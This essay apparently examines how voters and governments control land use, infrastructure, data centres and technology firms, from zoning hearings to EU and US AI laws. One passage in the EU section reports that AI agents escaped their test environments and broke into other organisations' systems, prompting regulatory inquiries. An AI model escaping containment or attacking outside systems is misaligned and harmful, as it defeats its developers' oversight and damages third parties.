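Japan gives neighbours much less say over a single building. National law defines 13 types of zone and what each allows, and local governments decide where each type applies. Owners can build housing in every type except the one reserved for industry. An official or a licensed private inspector approves any plan that meets the rules, generally without a hearing on whether it should go ahead. Japanese voters control land use mostly by electing the people who write the rules and draw the zoning maps. The system probably contributes to Tokyo's steady supply of new homes, as its admirers say, but Japanese houses also lose value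 quickly, which gives owners more reason to rebuild.

### Railways, power lines and other people's land

Railways and power lines cross many towns, so larger governments usually make the main decisions about them. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study a project's significant environmental effects, and the alternatives, before building, funding or approving it.

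In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the federal Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published a study of over 3,600 pages. It approved the line in December 2021. Eagle County in neighbouring Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the board hadn't fully examined the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might bring.

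All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision, although three gave their own reasons, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the other five in the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that the 1970 law is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over what a study covers, and an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects such as oil wells. A poor study doesn't automatically cancel an approval, unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the ruling clarified the old standard or created a new one.

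The 1970 law gives people information and a chance to comment, but not a veto. In practice, opponents' power came from being able to delay projects. More than three years after the approval, nobody had started building the railway. The ruling takes away much of that power. It strengthens the agency, which answers to an elected president and Congress, but leaves people in Eagle County with fewer ways to object to a project that their own representatives didn't propose.

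The ruling doesn't affect state environmental laws, and California's law is more demanding because it makes agencies reduce serious harm where they feasibly can. Soltas and Gruber report that about three in four Los Angeles developments with five or more homes go through some form of review under that law. Opponents appeal about a fifth of those reviews.

A power company answers to a state utility commission. Before it builds a large plant or transmission line, it usually needs a certificate that the public needs the project. It must file its costs and forecasts, and the commission's staff and consumer advocates can question its witnesses under oath. The Pentagon often struggles to get comparable cost data from a supplier with no competitors. The utility commission also sets the company's prices, so it can refuse to let the company charge customers for waste. Most states appoint their commissioners,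 but voters elect them in about ten. In November 2025, after several increases in power bills, Georgia's voters removed two commissioners.

Governments can also take land outright, a power called eminent domain in the United States and compulsory purchase elsewhere. The US Constitution requires a public use and fair payment. In *Euclid*, Baker argued that the state must pay a buyer when it takes her land for a road because she couldn't have foreseen it, but it can stop her from using the land to endanger others without paying her, because she always knows that such uses aren't allowed. He argued that Euclid's zoning went far beyond limits of that kind.

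Having to compensate owners makes voters notice what a decision costs. If Euclid had owed Ambler $7,500 for every acre, the council might have drawn a different zoning map. But compensation doesn't settle whether taking property is legitimate. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a redevelopment that included private businesses. More than 40 states tightened their eminent domain laws after a public backlash.

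### Who comes to the hearing?

Massachusetts towns must keep detailed minutes of public meetings, and many record each speaker's name and address. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used these minutes to find everyone who spoke about new housing at planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017. The researchers identified 3,123 people and matched 2,580 of them to the voter register.

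Of the comments, 63% opposed the project, 14.6% supported it and the rest were neutral. The speakers were about 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and 43% of them were women, compared with 51% of other voters. They had voted in half of recent elections, almost twice the usual rate. In Arlington, where the researchers also checked property records, homeowners made up 78% of the 85 speakers but only 61% of the town.

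These comments differ sharply from how the same towns voted. A Massachusetts law, Chapter 40B, lets developers bypass local zoning if they include enough affordable homes and the town has too few. In 2010 opponents put its repeal on the state ballot. In the towns studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law. In Cambridge 80% did, but only 40% of the comments at the city's hearings supported new housing.

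The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since someone can favour affordable housing in general and still have good reason to object to a particular building. The sample also leaves out every project that went ahead by right, which may annoy neighbours less. Even so, a board that judged public opinion by its hearings would be badly wrong.

The objections also change what developers build. In 2016 a developer wanted to turn an abandoned Cambridge warehouse into four homes. Neighbours complained about density, parking and sinking foundations, and the planning board asked for studies. Three months later the developer came back with a plan for three homes, each with twice as many parking spaces. In Worcester, a much poorer city, another developer cut a project from 36 homes to 24 and then withdrew it. Einstein and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the overall effect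 of hearings from such cases, because every town in the state had to invite public comment and there were no towns without hearings for comparison.

In a much larger study covering all city council business, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 meetings in 115 California cities. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year, and more people come when land use is on the agenda. Non-Hispanic white people made up 62% of speakers, compared with 46% of registered voters who didn't speak. The gap in home ownership was small, with 74% of speakers owning homes compared with 70% of non-speakers.

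Making it easier to attend doesn't seem to solve the problem. During the pandemic, 96 of these cities let residents speak live by phone or video, and 61 later stopped. Martin and Venugopal found that fewer people spoke after cities ended remote comment, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change, except perhaps in age. In the Massachusetts data, a speaker's age and sex didn't predict opposition to housing. Younger speakers might therefore object just as often, if the people with a reason to attend are still those who live next door to the proposed housing.

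### A hundred neighbours and 20,000 renters

An invented example shows why they have more reason to come. A developer proposes an apartment building that would cost each of 100 neighbours $2,000 in lost light, harder parking and lower property values, or $200,000 in total. By adding to the supply of homes, it would also save each of 20,000 renters across the region $20, or $400,000 in total. The building therefore yields a net benefit of $200,000. (This leaves out the landlords who would collect less rent and the people who would live in the building.)

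A neighbour with $2,000 at stake will gladly give up an evening to object. A renter with $20 at stake would probably spend more than that on travel and childcare to attend, and she is unlikely to have heard of the project anyway. The board hears many objectors and rejects the building, which leaves the region $200,000 worse off even though everyone has behaved reasonably.

In theory, the renters could pay the neighbours to accept the building. If each renter gave $12.50, every neighbour would receive $2,500 and both groups would be better off. But nobody can collect $12.50 from each of 20,000 people who don't know they have a stake. The developer may make a deal with the neighbours instead. A housing consultant told Einstein and colleagues that opposition typically ends in payments to neighbours, delays or changes to the project, all of which make the building more expensive.

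A bigger electorate doesn't always make a better decision, because every vote counts the same however much the voter stands to lose. If the building did $5,000 of damage to each of the 100 neighbours, the total harm would be $500,000 and the board would be right to refuse it. But if everyone in the region voted on it out of self-interest, it would still win by 20,000 votes to 100.

If the region considers 50 such buildings at once, each renter stands to save $1,000, which is enough to influence how she votes. She would never attend 50 hearings for $20 each, but she might support a candidate who promised one rule for all 50 buildings.

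### What delay costs

The real costs of permitting are harder to calculate, but it helps that landowners in Los Angeles can, unusually, take plans through the whole permitting process and then sell the land with permits ready to issue. Soltas and Gruber found 5,092 plots that sellers had listed both with and without permits between 1995 and 2024, and compared their asking prices with those of plots that remained without permits. Permits raised the price of vacant land by about 50%, or $48 a square foot for the average property. Because the method follows the same plots over time, good locations can't explain the difference.

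Developers who bought land with permits were also more likely to finish within four years, by about 10 percentage points over the 35% rate for similar projects without permits. This result is less certain because it compares different projects. Soltas and Gruber calculate that permitting explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in the city. Permitting includes the technical checks that catch unsafe buildings, so public hearings don't account for all of that third. The calculation leaves out any benefit to neighbours.

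Stuart Gabriel and Edward Kung studied every apartment project that the city permitted between 2010 and 2022. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Approval timelines really matter for housing* (2024), they estimate that cutting the length and uncertainty of approval by 25% would raise the rate of housing production by at least 11.9%, simply because projects already under way would finish sooner. The increase reaches 33% if faster approval also leads developers to start more projects, but that effect is harder to predict.

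The best-known estimate of the national cost of housing limits contains large miscalculations. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) calculated that limits on housing in productive places such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area had lowered American economic growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. They reasoned that high rents kept workers away from the cities where they would have produced the most. The economist Bryan Caplan noticed the miscalculations in 2021, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed them, as he reported in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* (Bet On It).

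Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment with the same main title, then tried to reproduce Hsieh and Moretti's related finding that looser rules in three productive cities would raise national output by 3.7%. Using their model, he found that output would fall, and he traced the difference to errors in their code. The results also depended on the unit in which the model measured population, which should make no difference. After he fixed that, looser rules raised output, but by roughly a hundredth of the original estimate. Hsieh rejects the critique in a referee report reprinted in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*.

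The unresolved dispute over the model makes the 3.7% and 36% figures unreliable. The evidence from Los Angeles doesn't depend on that model, so the case that slow permitting makes housing more expensive is much stronger than the case that it has held back the whole economy.

### Is the wrong public deciding?

The best argument for local control is that the harm from a building falls mostly on the people nearby, and they often know things that officials don't. At one Massachusetts hearing, a woman from Newburyport pointed out that a nearby road already flooded, which an official in the state capital would be unlikely to know, and that nobody had assessed the effect on existing homes.

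Cities have also redeveloped districts without this kind of public control. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government paid cities to clear districts that they considered slums. Boston demolished most of its West End in the late 1950s and forced out about 2,700 families, many of whom had been happy there. Across the country, clearance displaced hundreds of thousands of families, who were disproportionately black. Cities introduced many of today's hearings in response. Einstein and colleagues criticise the hearings but doubt that returning to a system dominated by developers would make housing much more affordable.

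But the people of the West End were mostly tenants, and tenants are underrepresented at the hearings. They needed protection from a government that wanted to knock down their homes. When a homeowner objects to apartments on someone else's empty plot, her own home isn't threatened, so the history of clearance supports her objection much less.

Critics of local control reply that the wrong group of voters decides, because many of the people who would live in a new building live elsewhere and can't vote in the town that refuses it. This is an example of the dispute over whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Towns can also use zoning to keep people out deliberately. After the Supreme Court struck down openly racial zoning in 1917, many suburbs required plots so large that poorer families, who were disproportionately black, couldn't afford them.

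### States take some of the power back

States give towns the power to zone, so they can also limit it. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one. Massachusetts did this with Chapter 40B in 1969. In 2025, Texas passed a law that weakened the neighbours' protest right from the 1920s. For most changes that allow more housing, the owners of 60% of the nearby land now have to sign a protest, up from 20%.

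California went further that year. In June, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 130, which exempts most housing in built-up areas from the state's environmental review if it fits local plans and the site is no larger than 20 acres. In October he signed Senate Bill 79, which makes cities in the most urban counties allow apartment buildings within half a mile of major rail and rapid bus stops. Buildings right beside the busiest stations can have up to about nine storeys. Cities may write their own plans for these areas, but the plans can't greatly reduce the total number of homes allowed.

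It is too early to judge SB 79 by finished buildings, because it took effect in July 2026 and Soltas and Gruber estimate that a standard block of 30 apartments in Los Angeles County takes 4.2 years from permit application to completion. Two earlier California laws had very different results from each other. From 2016 the state made cities approve small second homes on existing plots without case-by-case review, and annual permits for them rose from about 1,300 to more than 20,000 by 2022. A 2021 law that lets owners split a plot and build duplexes attracted very few applications, partly because cities could still impose awkward design rules. When a state overrides one local rule, towns may use another to the same effect.

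Los Angeles's city council voted to oppose SB 79 before it passed. Both the council and the state legislature are elected, so both could claim to represent voters. But the legislature also answers to renters in the suburbs and to people who have moved inland because they couldn't afford the city. It can write one rule for thousands of buildings, which gives those people a reason to pay attention. However, developers and construction unions can lobby one legislature more easily than hundreds of councils, and a general rule will sometimes allow a building on a road that floods.

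### Strong control before building, weak control after

The four questions have different answers for each of these controls:

| Control | Who authorises? | What can overseers see? | When can they stop it? | Who can contest it? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Permit by right | The council, in advance, through its code | The full plans, then the building | Before work starts, if the plans break a rule | Mainly the applicant |
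| Discretionary permit | A board or council, case by case | The plans and any studies it requests | Before work starts, for broad reasons | The applicant and neighbours, on appeal and in court |
| Federal environmental review | The agency that builds, funds or approves the project | The study and the public's comments | Before approval, though bad findings don't require a refusal | Affected people and groups, in courts that defer to the agency |
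| Utility certificate | A state commission | The company's costs and forecasts | Before work starts, and later by refusing to let customers pay for waste | Customers, consumer advocates and the company |
| Compulsory purchase | A legislature, or a body it empowers | The purpose and the valuation | Before the government takes the land | The owner, over the purpose and the price |

Overseers can see much more of a building than of a weapon. The plans are usually public, inspectors visit during construction, and anyone on the pavement can count the floors, so an owner who adds a storey without permission will probably get caught.

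A town can easily stop a building at first, but doing so soon becomes very hard. Once an owner has a valid permit and has spent a lot of money on construction, courts in most states won't let the town reverse its decision. New zoning rules also generally exempt existing buildings. The 1926 model act's notes describe this as almost universal practice, although the drafters chose not to require it. A town can still use safety and nuisance law to deal with unexpected problems, but it usually can't order an owner to take down a lawful building for being unpopular. Because mistakes are hard to correct later, boards have more reason to be cautious at the start.

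The right to contest a decision is unusually broad, but it favours people who already live nearby. Neighbours can appeal against a permit, but in most places a family that might have lived in a rejected building cannot challenge the decision and may not even know the building was proposed. Under California's Housing Accountability Act, however, if a city unlawfully rejects a housing project, the people who would have been eligible to live there can sue, and so can housing organisations on their behalf.

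## What can a town decide about a data centre?

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. The largest data centres can use as much electricity as a city. A local board can often reject a proposed data centre or set conditions on it, so voters in a small town have more direct control over this part of the AI business than over any other.

Boards judge a data centre much as they would a factory. Dexter Township (2026), a Michigan community, compared data centres with other industry on hazards, electricity and water in papers for its planning commission. A Michigan township's powers look roughly like this:

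| Matter | What the township can decide or negotiate | What it can't decide |
|--|--|--|
| Land | Whether to rezone a site, and how much of it to build on | Whether to ban a needed use everywhere in the township |
| Noise | A limit at the property line | Noise from sites in the next township |
| Water | The type of cooling, and repairs to neighbours' wells | Permits that the state or county issues |
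| Power | Whether such a large user suits the area | Electricity rates, which a state commission sets |
| Tax | Some breaks on local property tax | State tax exemptions |
| Computing | Nothing | What the computers train or run |

Zoning generally covers how people use land, not who they are, so it doesn't cover what a data centre computes. From the road, a building that trains a chatbot looks and sounds like one that stores hospital records. A zoning board that allowed one and refused the other would invite a lawsuit for acting arbitrarily. Even if the board could set a condition about software, it would struggle to enforce it, because the operator can load a different model without changing the building.

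### Saline Township says no

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the summer of 2025 Related Digital, part of a large property company, asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland so it could build a data centre on 250 of them. The planning commission rejected the request, and on 10 September the township board did too, by four votes to one. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that local emergency services weren't ready, according to Planet Detroit (2025). She added that demand for data centres was regional, with "no specific demand" in the township.

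Two days later, Related and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably keeping out a legitimate use of land. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that in Michigan the term covers more than shutting out poorer families. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), a township generally can't totally prohibit a lawful use for which there is a "demonstrated need" in the township or the surrounding area.

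Zink's point about regional demand therefore helped the developer. David Landry, a lawyer the township had hired, told residents that the surrounding area could reasonably include the whole county, The Sun Times News reported. The township's code had an industrial district that would have allowed a data centre, but the township had put no land in it. The developer's lawyers called the district "mere window dressing".

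The board settled, so no judge ruled on whether the township had broken this law. The township's insurance covered zoning suits only up to $500,000, including legal fees, The Sun Times News reported after interviewing the officials. The lawyers had also mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called such an outcome rare, but a judgment that size would have come to about $22,000 per resident in Saline Township. He also warned that the developer might partner with a public university. Public universities are exempt from local zoning, so the township could have ended up with a data centre but no taxes from it and no control over the site.

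The board voted 4–1 to settle, with only Supervisor James Marion against. The parties filed the agreement in court on 15 October, five weeks after the board's refusal. Related promised $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, gave up cooling that uses a lot of water, and agreed to replace neighbours' wells if they failed. These are real gains, and the township won them because it had the power to refuse. But none of the terms that local news outlets reported concerns what the computers will be used for. WXYZ's *Judge rules against motion to intervene in Saline Township data center agreement* puts the site's power demand at more than a gigawatt and names Oracle and OpenAI as its users.

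Residents had a harder time contesting the settlement than the developer had contesting the refusal. In January 2026 the board voted 5–0 to change the site's label on the zoning map from industrial back to agricultural. The vote didn't affect the project, but it ended the residents' chance of a referendum, which frustrated them (ClickOnDetroit, 2026). Related said the vote only made the map match the settlement. In February a judge refused to let Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, join the lawsuit, because the case was already over.

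The township won one later argument. Its settlement, made when the project was worth $4.8 billion, required it to halve the project's property tax for 12 years. By July 2026 the developer, Related, valued the project at $43 billion and wanted the tax break on all of it, which would have saved the company about $147 million a year. The board granted the break on only the original $4.8 billion, which reduced the saving to less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). About 90% of the $147 million would otherwise have gone to schools and the county, so a board that 2,277 people elect was deciding about money that mostly belonged to a much larger public. Related said it was examining whether the board's decision was valid, and a resident asked the state's tax commission to stop even the smaller break.

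### Forty votes out of 41

Voters elsewhere made similar decisions themselves. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count by the news channel CNBC of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026. CNBC described them all as restrictions, but 13 were proposals to allow or support data centres, and voters rejected all 13. They passed 27 of the other 28, which were proposals to limit data centres or express opposition to them.

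*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the measures that passed include 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception to voters' support for limits. Its voters turned down a proposal for extra review of certain developments, including data centres. The industry preferred that result, but the vote did not approve a data centre.

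These towns aren't a fair sample of the country. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tally for a lobbying firm, reports that residents' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures known by September, and people who are happy with a data centre seldom start a petition. Still, opposition seems common outside these towns too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

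At housing hearings in Massachusetts, speakers were far more opposed to new building than voters in the same towns. On data centres, speakers and voters seem to agree, so a board has less reason to dismiss speakers as unrepresentative. But only the town's residents vote, and they bear the noise and traffic, while most of the people who use the computing live elsewhere.

Voters have also used recalls against officials. Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners on the same day. *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) reports that at least 28 Michigan officials faced recall efforts, but only one effort reached the November ballot. It targeted Elaine Ferris, a Mason city councillor, who says she had voted for zoning rules to protect the city before any developer arrived. Recalls target the officials voters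 can remove, who may have had little power over the outcome.

Developers can challenge a town's ban in court. One sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in August over a one-year moratorium. Opponents of data centres can sue too, but in November a judge dismissed a suit against a county's approval of one in Illinois (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*).

### Are voters objecting to the building or to AI?

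The simpler explanation for these votes is that people don't want the burdens of a data centre near their homes. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, concluded in an early report that opposition was largely about local concerns such as electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space. The measures fit this explanation, since many apply to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, whether the computers belong to an AI company or a bank. Marion explained his position in Saline Township by saying, "We're a farming rural township, and that's what we want to stay."

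On the other interpretation, people are worried about AI and are using the only direct vote they have. The reasons they give in public don't rule this out, because a planning board can refuse a project over noise but not over the jobs that the applicant's AI might replace. A well-advised opponent will therefore talk about noise whatever her real worry is. Protesters outside New York's City Hall in October did object to AI and data centres together.

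The timing of the opposition is also weak evidence that people object to AI itself. Opposition has grown as AI has become more powerful, but data centres have also become much bigger over the same period, and people would probably object to a gigawatt site even if it only stored photos.

Polls like the one in Ohio measure how many people object without showing why. A pollster could find out by asking half of a sample about a data centre for AI and the other half about one for bank records, with the same size, water use and power use. If support were much lower in the group asked about AI, fear of the technology would explain some of the opposition. The pollster could then ask both groups whether they would accept the data centre in return for lower electricity bills. People who object mainly to the costs should be easier to win over than people who object to AI.

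For now, there is stronger evidence that towns vote no because of local effects, since bills, noise and lost farmland are enough to explain the result. Many voters probably object both to these effects and to AI itself. A developer can pay for new power lines and quieter fans, but no concession about the site will satisfy people who object to AI itself. Those people can also vote on more than local measures. On the same day, Ohio elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate, where he can vote on AI laws, after he made data centres a central issue in his campaign.

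### Stopped, delayed or moved?

Estimates of how much construction local opposition has prevented depend heavily on what is counted. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, sells its detailed findings. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the figure for the next three months at 45 projects worth $68 billion.

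Relae, a climate company, uses a narrower measure, counting only projects stopped because of community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Excluding delayed projects matters because they may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's first report, covering about two years, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Yet the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) described all 75 of the later projects as "successfully blocked".

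In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists causes other than opposition, including power constraints and shortages of grid equipment.

Some blocked projects moved to other sites. Exponent (2025) points out that several large projects in Data Center Watch's first report had no local group opposing them. The company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. The University of Michigan likewise considered another site for a $1.2 billion data centre after Ypsilanti Township, in the same county as Saline, objected to the first, and the new site was next to a neighbourhood that already had more than its share of pollution.

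A single refusal mostly changes where a company builds. If Saline Township had won in court, OpenAI could have used computers in another county, and ChatGPT would have given the township's residents the same answers. Many refusals together could have a larger effect by making computing scarcer and more expensive. State governments can also make it harder for a company to build in a neighbouring town. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and New York's governor later announced one on new hyperscale sites, the largest kind.

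But even a real shortage would limit how much computing AI companies have, not what they do with it. A company short of computing would presumably keep its most profitable work, so a voter who opposed a data centre because she feared AI surveillance couldn't be sure that the company would give up surveillance. Local fights may still lead to national rules, as Huq hopes, but the change in how companies behave would then come from those rules.

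### When the software needs the city

Cities have had more success with software that depends on their streets and homes, although they often acted late. Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 without a taxi licence. It kept operating after regulators ordered it to stop within months, and in 2013 California created a new type of licence for companies like it. By then many people relied on the service, so the state was deciding how to regulate it rather than whether to allow it.

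In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a city rule that required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. A year later the Texas legislature replaced local rules, including Austin's, with a weaker statewide law, and both companies returned.

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to visitors, spread in much the same way. New York State had banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days, but New York City struggled to catch thousands of hosts one at a time. In September 2023 the city began enforcing a law that requires hosts to register and forbids platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. Short-stay listings fell by more than 80% within months. The law worked because every listing has an address in the city, and because it put the duty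 on the few companies that handle bookings.

In Toronto, a public body negotiated about software before anyone had built anything. Waterfront Toronto, an agency of the federal, provincial and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs in October 2017 to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on the lakefront. Sidewalk, a sister company of Google, wanted to fill the district with sensors to help manage traffic, energy and waste. A year later Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as Sidewalk's adviser because it wouldn't guarantee that every company collecting data there would immediately remove identifying details from it.

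In June 2019 Sidewalk published a plan for 190 acres. The agency limited it to the original 12 acres and insisted that the information be governed by existing privacy law rather than by a new data trust Sidewalk had designed. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020 and blamed the pandemic's economic uncertainty. Its critics credited public opposition. Both explanations may be right, since a smaller project with stricter terms was probably less able to survive a downturn.

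Waterfront Toronto was choosing a partner for land it largely controlled, so it could make data privacy a condition of the deal, as any landowner can with a tenant. Saline Township was deciding what private owners could do with their own fields, so it was limited to bargaining over noise, wells and farmland.

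## What democratic control do technology companies already face?

Saline Township could bargain over a data centre's noise but had no power over what the centre's computers would do. Higher levels of government can regulate the software itself. The European Union (EU) has passed three major laws on platforms and AI, and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Congress has done much less, although polls suggest that most Americans want it to act.

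### Europe's three laws

The Digital Services Act governs what online platforms show people and how they treat users. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, such a service must assess how it might spread illegal content, distort elections or harm children, and then reduce those risks. It must also pay for an outside audit, give approved researchers access to data, and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. If the service removes a post, the person who posted it can demand a reason and take the dispute to an independent body, though that body can't force the service to restore the post.

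The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can act quickly. In spring 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission believed that TikTok should first have assessed whether the rewards were addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards two days after the Commission threatened to do so, and later made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU.

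In December 2025, two years after opening a case, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for its misleading "verified" badges, its poor archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to data. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Later that month the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions.

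The Digital Markets Act addresses market power by setting rules for "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. Apple has to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from rival stores. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under this law. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and each of these fines was about 0.15%. The rules also delay some products for Europeans. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, after its managers cited the difficulty of complying with new laws.

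The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer that trains one with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market.

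The first big case may be about tests rather than a product on sale. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

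*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If that argument were rejected, a developer would have no obligations under the Act until a model was nearly ready for sale, even if the model had already attacked someone.

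### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of the most capable AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A covered company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

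New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers above the same revenue threshold and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

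The state fines are tiny beside the European ones:

| Law | Maximum fine | Can officials take a product off the market? |
|--|--|--|
| Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide revenue | Yes, temporarily, in serious cases |
| Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide revenue, 20% for repeat offences | No, but they can order changes or, after repeated violations, a sale of part of the business |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
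| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

An AI company with $20 billion in revenue could owe the EU $600 million for conduct that would cost it $1 million in California.

Legislators in California and New York voted for stricter rules than their governors accepted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 New York's legislature passed RAISE, with a similar ban and fines of up to $30 million, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version without the ban. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against both bills. The governors were elected too, so these were democratic decisions, but the industry had to persuade only one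 official in each state to block or weaken the bill.

California also took power away from its own cities. SB 53 forbids them to pass new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Older federal laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, but technology companies have to obey the same laws as other businesses. Antitrust law is the most powerful of these, because a judge can break up a company, but it is also the slowest. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 he banned its exclusive deals and made it share some search data with rivals. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines during the case. Another judge rejected the government's case against Meta in November 2025, almost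 five years after it began, because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it obtains an order and seeks a penalty if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012, broke it, and paid $5 billion in 2019. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and far more than the fines Apple and Meta received under Europe's newer law.

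In September 2026 the FTC revealed that it was investigating possible harm to consumers across the AI industry. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), President Trump had warned AI companies that they could face criminal and regulatory action if they slowed their work. He then invited their leaders to the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing, announced the investigation the next morning, and within days joined the task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies.

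Austin suspects that the administration is keeping the investigation in reserve as a threat. Nobody has proved this, but the companies have reason to wonder whether it is true. The FTC's authority comes from Congress, so an investigation of consumer harm can be a form of democratic control. But Congress never voted to make AI companies go faster, and a president who used the FTC for that purpose would be exercising his own control rather than democratic control.

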